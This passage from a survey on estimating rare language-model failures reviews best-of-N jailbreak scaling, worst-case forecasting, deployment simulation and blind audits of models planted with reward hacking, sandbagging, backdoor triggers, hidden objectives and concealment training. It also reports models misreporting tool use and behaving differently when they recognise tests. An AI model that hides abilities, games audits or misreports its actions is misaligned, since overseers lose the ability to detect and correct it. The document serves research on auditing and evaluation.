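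Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found this weakness in practice. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering text and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because the two parts of the activations are not independent. They also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know for a new model.

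Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for instance, might consist of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. The method starts from many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Recombination could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily, since it tends to overestimate, which may be the better error to make about a catastrophic failure.

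None of this is close to a usable test for a deployed chatbot. The experiments cover single-token outputs from models with at most four layers, while most dangerous behaviour involves a long answer or a series of actions.

### How failures accumulate over repeated attempts

Evaluators often ask a model each question once. Angell and colleagues show how many failures this can miss. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

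| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer | 10,000 answers | Relative miss rate of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 97% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 96% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 98% |

Errors by the judge could account for part of this. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would appear to have failed at least once after 10,000 answers to each, even if the model never failed.

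Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by reviewing every apparent success by hand. They made the same sort of random changes to spelling and capitalisation as Feng and colleagues, trying up to 10,000 altered versions of each of 159 requests. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each request once, unaltered, only one (0.6%) succeeded. The success rate was 41% after 100 altered versions of each request and 78% after 10,000. A single unaltered attempt therefore missed about 99% of the failures that the longer search found.

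Across many models, Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after N attempts roughly followed the formula

−ln(success rate) = a·N⁻ᵇ.

The other values in this table come from a curve through the two measured rates for altered requests, with a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28.

| Attempts per request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 100 | 41% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 78% (measured) |
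| 100,000 | 88% |

The rate for a single attempt is the least certain, because the formula is meant for large N. The table also shows why it is hard to tell when to stop searching. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 attempts raises the rate by only 10 percentage points, but nearly half of the requests that had not failed in the first 10,000 would fail in the longer search.

#### Where the power law comes from

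Under the formula, repeated attempts succeed much more slowly than they should for any single request. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially with N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the slower pattern comes from averaging over requests with very different values of p.

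Suppose the requests' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1/(N + 1),

or about 1% after 100 attempts. If every request had the average probability of 50% instead, the share would be less than 1 in 10³⁰. Almost all of the difference comes from the few requests with a very small p.

For the general case, suppose the density of requests near p = 0 is C·pᵇ⁻¹. When N is large, only small values of p matter and (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e⁻ᴺᵖ. The unbroken share is then approximately

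∫ e⁻ᴺᵖ · C·pᵇ⁻¹ dp = C·Γ(b)·N⁻ᵇ,

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for any given b. Once most requests have been broken, −ln(success rate) is almost equal to the unbroken share, so it follows the same law. A small b means that many requests have a tiny chance of success and that the search will go on finding new failures for a long time. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in N can arise only if the density of p has this shape near zero.

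This explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues noticed. Attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law because every request in the set could be broken within the budget, so there was no long tail of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the average.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the attack success rate follows a clean power law. It also argues that the switch to faster, exponential growth that other researchers reported at large N is consistent with the limited size of the test sets. This fits the derivation, because any set of 159 requests has a hardest one, and once N is well above 1/p for that request, no harder requests remain to slow the growth. Ordinary users and attackers can keep coming up with new requests, so the faster growth may be due more to the test set than to the model.

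#### How well the curve predicts

Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were good for models with lower final success rates but consistently too low for models with higher rates, which is the less safe kind of error.

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend fitting a distribution to the individual requests' success probabilities and calculating the curve from that. A request with no successes in 1,000 attempts could have a p of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 billion, so their method treats its p only as lying somewhere below 1 in 1,000, and chooses a distribution that puts the right share of requests there. In simulations where they knew the true exponent b, this reduced the relative error by about a factor of ten compared with fitting the curve directly.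 Feng and colleagues use a similar method with a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for modelling probabilities.

However, the shape of the distribution below 1 in 1,000 is still an assumption. If some requests can never succeed, the success rate will level off below 100%, and a short test can't distinguish those requests from ones that would succeed once in a million attempts.

### Forecasting the worst query

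An evaluator may also want to know how a model will behave when it receives many more queries than the test contained. Jones and colleagues forecast this from each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query draws out the unwanted behaviour. A query can get a safe answer in a test and still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, so these probabilities show how close the test came to a failure.

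They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share S(ψ) of queries above a high score falls exponentially:

ln S(ψ) = r − sψ.

Jones and colleagues fit r and s to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among n later queries should be near the level that only 1 in n queries exceeds. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n and solving gives

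ψ(n) = (ln n + r)/s.

In terms of the original probability, this is

−ln p(n) = c·n⁻ᵏ, with k = 1/s and c = exp(−r/s).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst query is therefore 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, among 10,000 queries, about 1 in 2,400 among 100,000, and about 1 in 340 among a million.

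#### Forecast errors

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. In most experiments, they calculated, without sampling, the probability that the tested model would give one specific harmful sentence. They used the probabilities from a smaller set of queries to forecast the largest probability in a larger set.

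The table gives the average error as a factor, converted from the reported logarithmic errors. A value of 20 means the forecast was typically 20 times too high or too low. The extrapolation distance ranges from 10-fold in the bottom left to 900-fold in the top right.

| Test queries | 10,000 later queries | 50,000 later queries | 90,000 later queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 141 | 157 | 22 |
| 200 | 64 | 66 | 15 |
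| 500 | 25 | 51 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 23 | 16 |

The size of the test mattered more than the distance. The apparent improvement at 90,000 may be chance, because there were only enough queries for one comparison of that size per topic and model. A few very bad forecasts can also strongly affect these averages. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. About 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest ones.

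The average error in absolute terms was still under 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were closer in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, typically off by a factor of about 1.5. In that experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. When no test query had more than a 50% chance of success but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

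Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all the queries. When they forecast from 1,000 test queries, the average error grew slowly with the number of queries covered, from a factor of 14 at 10,000 queries to a factor of 23 at 500,000. They believe the method could extend to billions of queries, but no one has tested this experimentally.

#### What the tail leaves out

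In all of these experiments, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, and the assumption that they are the same is much more doubtful than the choice of curve.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 queries in real use is of an unusual kind on which the model fails 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The evaluator may then fit a curve that describes the familiar queries perfectly but fails to predict about 100 failures in ten million uses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) analyses this problem as the mild end of a continuum. At the other end, the unusual kind appears only after release, so a larger test doesn't help.

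A new product feature could introduce such queries, as could a jailbreak that spreads online or an attacker who adapts to the model.

### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has published a direct comparison of failure rates forecast before a model's release with those measured afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last reply and had the new model write one instead. An automated judge counted failures in 20 categories, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. After release, the same judge counted failures in real conversations with the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as a complement to red-teaming, and the company has begun to use it before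 releases.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for two earlier models were retrospective.

Across the three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of failure are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful when rates changed, beating that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

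The simulation also did better than a standard set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected from conversations where earlier models failed. For changes of at least that size, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, little better than chance. Prompts chosen because they cause failures are a poor guide to how often failures occur.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, 21 times as many. To find the cause, they reran the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than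 from a change in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

In these comparisons, the same judge produced both the forecast and the measured rate, so any failure it doesn't recognise is missing from both. The data also exclude business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, where failure rates may differ.

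Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations and a similar share of those from simulated conversations. A low failure rate in an obvious test may therefore not carry over to real use, however many prompts the test contains.

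#### Old conversations and new uses

A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), shows the effect of using out-of-date test queries. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the simulation with about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, dating from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results for five OpenAI models with failure rates in real use.

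Forecasts based on the old WildChat conversations were more accurate than one might expect. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and the correlation was 0.65. But the errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting completed work or lying about tools. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and includes little use of this kind. The forecasts were thus much less accurate where people had started using the models differently than they had two years earlier.

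Even recent conversations are of limited help with the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. They add that this would not be enough if a new model can do things that the old conversations never prompt it to try.

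## Language models with planted behaviours

Planting failures in a language model lets researchers measure a search's true recall, at least for those failures, as it does for small networks and ordinary software. Re-tests and forecasts can't provide this measurement. Researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it. Researchers often call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

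Average recall in these tests has ranged from about 20% to 100%. It depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour and how hard they trained the model to conceal it. Giving auditors more access has a less predictable effect.

### Auditing games

An auditing game is a blind test of human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a reward-hacking objective in a language model, so that it aimed for high scores in training instead of what its developers wanted. They also trained the model to conceal this. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

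With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The rate also covers only how often a team finds this one objective, so it doesn't measure what share of different objectives a team would find.

Anthropic later tested its pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, and on two harmless models (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Catching three out of three is still compatible with a true detection rate of 37%, because an audit with that rate would catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The result also applies only to sabotage that a model makes no effort to hide.

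Auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its true abilities during a test. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. They gave some of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to examine the models through prompts, transcripts and internal activations. They then had 80 more hours, when they could also train the models on a few correct answers. The table gives the auditors' estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

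| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% (missed) | 96% (found) |
| Oak | Sandbags on security challenges | 93% (found) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

After the first phase, the auditors were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their recall was one out of two in both phases, but they found a different model each time. Training on a single correct example exposed Cedar by sharply raising its scores. The auditors ran out of time to try the same training on the security challenges, and later analysis suggests it would have exposed Oak.

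An audit's recall means little without its false-alarm rate, because flagging every model would give a recall of 100%. The auditors came close to doing that in the first phase, when they flagged four of the five models. Taylor and colleagues consider one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, too few to estimate either rate.

### Recovering a hidden ability

The sandbagging models were password-locked, meaning that they performed well only when the input contained a particular password or format. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this technique in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to measure how well training can recover an ability that a model doesn't show. Without the password, their models imitated a much weaker one. The password reveals the full ability, so it is possible to calculate the share recovered:

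(score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

For example, if a model solves 10% of problems when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after training without the password, the training has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, one good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model stayed below its full ability however many were used. This is a problem for evaluators whose model is better at a task than anyone who could write the examples.

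Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise right answers. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on maths, because the locked model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

The high recovery rates may partly reflect how the researchers locked the models. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a natural hidden ability may be less prominent inside the model than one they strengthened before locking the model. Both points suggest that a natural ability would be harder to recover.

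Recovering an ability is also easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. In the sandbagging game, one correct example restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but training sometimes improved the harmless models too. A higher score after training therefore doesn't by itself show that a model was concealing an ability, though this may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do.

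### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

Human auditing games are slow, and people can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and had an AI agent audit them. Some of the models flatter users, others invent citations about AI safety, and others quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

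Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 made-up documents that described it. Many of the resulting models readily admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers then trained every model not to admit it, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question a model at length and then had to offer ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

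Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against admitting them. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the same behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. The miss rate therefore rose from 49% to 78%.

Both changes contributed, but their effects depended on the tool. The most successful tool asked models to continue raw text. On document-trained models, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training and 82.6% after the stronger, so teaching these models not to admit the behaviour made it only slightly harder to find. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Continuing text probably works well on document-trained models because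 they were trained on thousands of documents about their own fault. A natural failure would not normally come with such documents, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the tool would find one.

Recall also varied greatly between behaviours. Petri, in the table, is an automated auditing program that had already held several hundred conversations with each model. The agent could read summaries of the 50 most worrying of these conversations.

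| Planted behaviour | Found by ordinary chat | Found with an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information that might lead to harm to animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
| Scepticism about AI regulation, one model | 1 of 16 runs | 15 of 16 (text completion) |

Petri helped the agent find one behaviour but made a second harder to find, because the agent relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own. Another planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue.

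Repeated runs would raise recall on behaviours that the agent finds only occasionally. But 16 runs produce 160 guesses, and an auditor of a real model has no answer key for identifying the right one. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the agent knows this, so the scores include no penalty for false alarms.

A low score can also mean that the planting failed, since an auditor who reports nothing about a model that hardly ever misbehaves has not necessarily missed much. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 smaller models from the same benchmark and kept only the seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour.

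### Searching for backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger is secret text that makes a model ignore its safety training. In *Competition Report* (2024), Rando, Croce and colleagues describe a contest to recover five triggers, each planted in a different copy of Llama-2 7B. Twelve teams submitted valid entries. One participant found one trigger exactly and all of another except its final exclamation mark, so exact recall was one out of five.

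The results look very different on the contest's own score. The organisers added each submitted text to 2,300 questions and used a program to rate how safe the models' answers were. The five models' average ratings added up to 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted ones. The winning team's texts lowered the total to −33.4, which is 91% of the way to the planted triggers' total, and the median entry got about halfway.

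On one model, the winning team found a text that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but produced even more harmful answers than the trigger did. The team had found a failure that nobody planted. This counts as a success for a tester who wants to know whether safety training can fail, but it doesn't reveal what a saboteur put into the model.

These results probably overstate what an auditor could do with a single suspicious model. The top two entries looked for differences among the five models, and Rando and colleagues say a real auditor is unlikely to have such a set. Participants also knew that every model had a trigger and received hints about its form.

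### Recall by access

Auditors with more access did not always find more. The table shows results for different kinds of access, including results from two studies not yet described. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of test conversations in parallel. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares 33 specially trained models with the same models before that training.

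| Access | Study | Planted behaviours found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% of runs |
| Ordinary chat, up to 50 prompts | Minder and colleagues | 39% of models |
| Many parallel conversations | Anthropic | 7 of 10 behaviours |
| Control of the text format, best tool | Sheshadri and colleagues | 58.0% of runs |
| Internal activations, worst tool | Sheshadri and colleagues | 22.3% of runs |
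| Activations before and after the special training | Minder and colleagues | 91% of models |
| Prompts and activations | Taylor and colleagues | 1 of 2, with 3 of 3 harmless models flagged |
| Permission to train the model | Taylor and colleagues | 1 of 2, with 2 of 3 harmless models flagged |
| Weights of five related models | Rando and colleagues | 1 of 5 triggers exactly |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the models, auditors and definitions of success differ. Comparisons within a study are safer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in about 35% of runs whether or not it could control the text format. The rate rose to between 52% and 58% only when a second model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had to write its own inputs for text completion, it never used the tool.

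On the document-trained models, five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against admission was weaker, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points when that training was stronger. The worst tool altered activations to make models more honest, but this often led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

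Sometimes the agent failed to use the right clue from a tool. One planted behaviour was to write programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A tool that labels patterns in activations pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent still asked general questions about coding and puzzles, and missed the behaviour. A more capable auditor might have found it with the same access.

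The 91% in the table is the share of cases in which an agent identified at least the general subject of a model's special training. Minder and colleagues ran each model and its earlier version on the same random web text, measured how their activations differed over the first few tokens, and gave the agent a description of the differences in words. The agent could also send five prompts to both versions. It identified most of the details of the training in only 30% of cases, compared with 1% for an agent limited to chat. The method requires the earlier version of the model, which developers have but outside auditors often do not.

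### Whether the figures carry over to natural failures

The bias appears to depend on the tool. When auditors compare activations, their recall on planted behaviours is probably higher than it would be on natural failures. When they audit by prompting, some evidence suggests it is higher and some suggests it is lower.

Minder and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that planted behaviours can be too easy to find. Training a model on one narrow subject leaves a trace even in how it handles unrelated text. They found little or no such trace from the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. When they retrained some models on equal amounts of narrow and unrelated material, the agents no longer scored above the minimum for identifying the general subject. If natural failures come from broad training, an auditor can't expect anything like 91% from this method.

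Narrow training can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a gentler method to retrain 80 older models with planted decision rules. The original models had lost some of their ability to converse. In the models that regained the most general ability, one tool for reading activations also tended to become more useful for recovering the rule.

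Wang and colleagues then built 163 medical models with a bias about a patient's race, gender or age. An auditing agent did best on the race-biased models and worst on the age-biased ones. Race-biased models that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias through their activations, while gender-biased models that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less. These are correlations, but they suggest that more realistic models are not always harder, or always easier, to audit.

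Unlike narrow training, deliberate concealment can make planted behaviours harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that come to sandbag by accident. A model that develops its own reasons for sandbagging might reveal them in its written reasoning, or might resist attempts to recover its abilities.

If a model recognises a test, that could have the same effect as concealment. Kane and colleagues simulated this with five small models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. They tried ten kinds of attack without that cue and drew 100 answers per attack from each model. The models misbehaved no more often than control models without the planted behaviour, so the attacks could not tell the two groups apart. The cue was artificial, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.2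 labels nearly all records of traditional evaluations as tests, which shows that a natural version is possible.

#### Failures that nobody planted

Some of these auditing methods have also found failures that nobody planted. Anthropic's conversation agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found behaviours in Claude 4 that the company later described in its safety report, though nobody knows how many others it missed.

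Sheshadri and colleagues found an unplanned failure in their own benchmark. A mistake in the training data had taught many of the models to continue past their answer and write the user's next message. The researchers found this behaviour in 20.3% of the agent's transcripts they sampled, so they corrected the data and repeated all the experiments. The failure was common and easy to recognise, but they discovered it only when they searched the transcripts for behaviours other than the planted ones. An auditor looking for one kind of failure could easily miss another.

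Kane and colleagues tested their own method on a rarer natural failure, in which the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. Their ordinary test prompts did not trigger this, although an earlier, much larger search had found prompts that did. They then trained a small random part of the model on examples of the behaviour, on the theory that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already tends towards it.

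When only 5% of the trainable values could change, the model reached 64% of the level it reached when all of them could. It reached 0% for two behaviours that the large search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The same method had separated all five small planted models from their controls, so in this case a result on planted behaviours carried over to a natural one.

However, the method needs examples of the suspected behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) says that most ways of detecting unusual behaviour also depend on such examples, and proposes comparing a model with a clean reference version instead. Tests with planted behaviours can hide this weakness because the person who chooses the examples often knows what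 the researchers planted. In a real audit, there are no examples of a failure that nobody has thought of, and high recall on known behaviours gives little reason to expect the auditor to find it.

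## Correcting an estimate from an incomplete search

An evaluator who knows roughly what share of failures a search finds (its recall) can estimate the total number of failures by dividing the number found by that share. The estimate is only as accurate as the recall figure, and it assumes that the reported failures were real.

### Dividing by recall

Suppose that some allowed input makes the system fail in a share θ of the test scenarios, and that the search finds each failing scenario with probability r. If the search raises no false alarms, the share of scenarios it reports as failing will on average be

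p = r·θ, so θ ≈ p/r.

If a search of 400 scenarios finds 12 failures, the observed rate is 3%. To measure recall, the evaluator runs the same search with the same budget on 20 scenarios that contain planted failures. The search finds failures in 14 of them, a recall of 70%. The corrected rate is 3%/0.7 = 4.3%, or about 17 failing scenarios instead of 12.

Twenty planted failures are too few to pin down the recall. Finding 14 of 20 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a recall between 46% and 88%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 3.4% to 6.6%. If the 400 scenarios are a random sample from a larger set, the count of 12 also depends on chance, and allowing for both gives a range of about 2.3% to 8.0%. (Among the 400 themselves, the rate can't be below 3%, because 12 are known to fail.)

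Planting 200 failures and finding 140 would narrow the range from 3.4–6.6% to about 3.9–4.8%. But all these ranges are valid only if natural failures are as easy to find as planted ones. If the search finds only 30% of natural failures, the corrected rate is 10%, which is outside all of them.

Using the recall measured on one network to correct the estimate for another can give a badly wrong answer. Exact failure counts are available for small digit-classification networks trained by Tjeng and colleagues. On the network trained for the smallest perturbation radius, PGD found 89% of the failures that required altering the image. On the network trained for the largest radius, it found such failures for 13.1% of the images. Dividing 13.1% by 0.89 gives 14.7%, but the true figure was 22.9%.

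The recall must also have the same unit as the rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automated quality check on an assistant that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that a human reviewer found. This 22% recall is per kind of problem, so a problem that occurs in 50 conversations counts only once. The recall therefore can't properly correct a failure rate per conversation. Zhang and colleagues make that correction anyway as an illustration, and warn that the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

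### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge that mistakes harmless answers for failures pushes the observed rate up, while an incomplete search pushes it down. Let s be the sensitivity, the probability that a failing scenario ends up as a reported failure. This covers the search and the judge together, since the search has to trigger the failure and the judge has to recognise it. Let f be the false-positive rate, the probability that a scenario with no failure is reported as one. The observed rate is then

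p = s·θ + f·(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f)/(s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. With f = 0, the formula reduces to dividing by recall.

In the example, suppose the search triggers 70% of failures and the judge recognises 90% of those, so s = 63%. The corrected rate then depends heavily on f:

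| False-positive rate per scenario | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 0% |

Even a false-positive rate f of 1% would account for about 4 of the 12 reported failures, and at 3% all 12 could be false alarms. When failures are this rare, the best remedy is to have people check every reported one. Checking 12 scenarios takes little time, and if the checkers are reliable, it brings f close to zero.

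Here f applies to the whole search of a scenario, not to one answer, because false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. A bigger search budget therefore raises both recall and false positives.

### How far off the judges are

Several studies from 2026 show that judge errors are large enough to change conclusions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers, which two small Llama models gave under one attack. One of the researchers labelled them all by hand and counted 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%. The table shows four of the judges, with rates calculated from their error counts.

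| Judge | Successes missed, of 48 | Other answers counted as successes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |

OpenAI Moderation came within a percentage point of the hand count even though it missed nearly three quarters of the successes, because its false alarms nearly offset the misses. A plausible total is therefore not evidence that a judge identifies successes correctly. One person made the hand labels, and another annotator might have labeled some cases differently. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

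Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others require an answer that could plausibly do damage. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Other comparisons gave similar results. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges against human labels. On 330 answers that were not outright refusals, the judge from JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the attacks it counted as successes had failed. JADES, the best of the six, still counted 3.9% of the failed attacks in that set as successes, and 5.8% in another set. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, replaced the default judges in Garak, a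 widely used program for testing language models, while keeping the same attacks and answers. The old and new judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and a category's reported success rate could change by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

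The direction of the error matters for an evaluator who wants a lower bound. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 answers with human labels, on which four judges did only slightly better than chance. The figure exaggerates how bad they are in general, because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many easy refusals. But those are exactly the answers that make up a reported success rate. In one comparison, Best-of-N, the attack that tries thousands of altered versions of a request, had the highest reported rate of the attacks tested. After the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful, it had the lowest. (Hughes and colleagues' own results for this attack are less exposed to the problem, since they reviewed every apparent success by hand.)

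Multiplying the reported success rate by the share of reported successes that are real removes false alarms, but it doesn't add back the failures that the search or the judge missed. The share also depends on how common real successes are, so it doesn't carry over to a safer model. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with assumed but realistic numbers. A simple pattern-matching judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of other answers. If 5% of attacks really succeed, the judge flags 33% of answers as successes, and only 14% of those flags are correct. Passing the flagged answers to a second judge raises that share to 57%, provided the two judges make unrelated mistakes. Two judges that use the same underlying model with different prompts would probably fail on the same answers, so the second would help much less.

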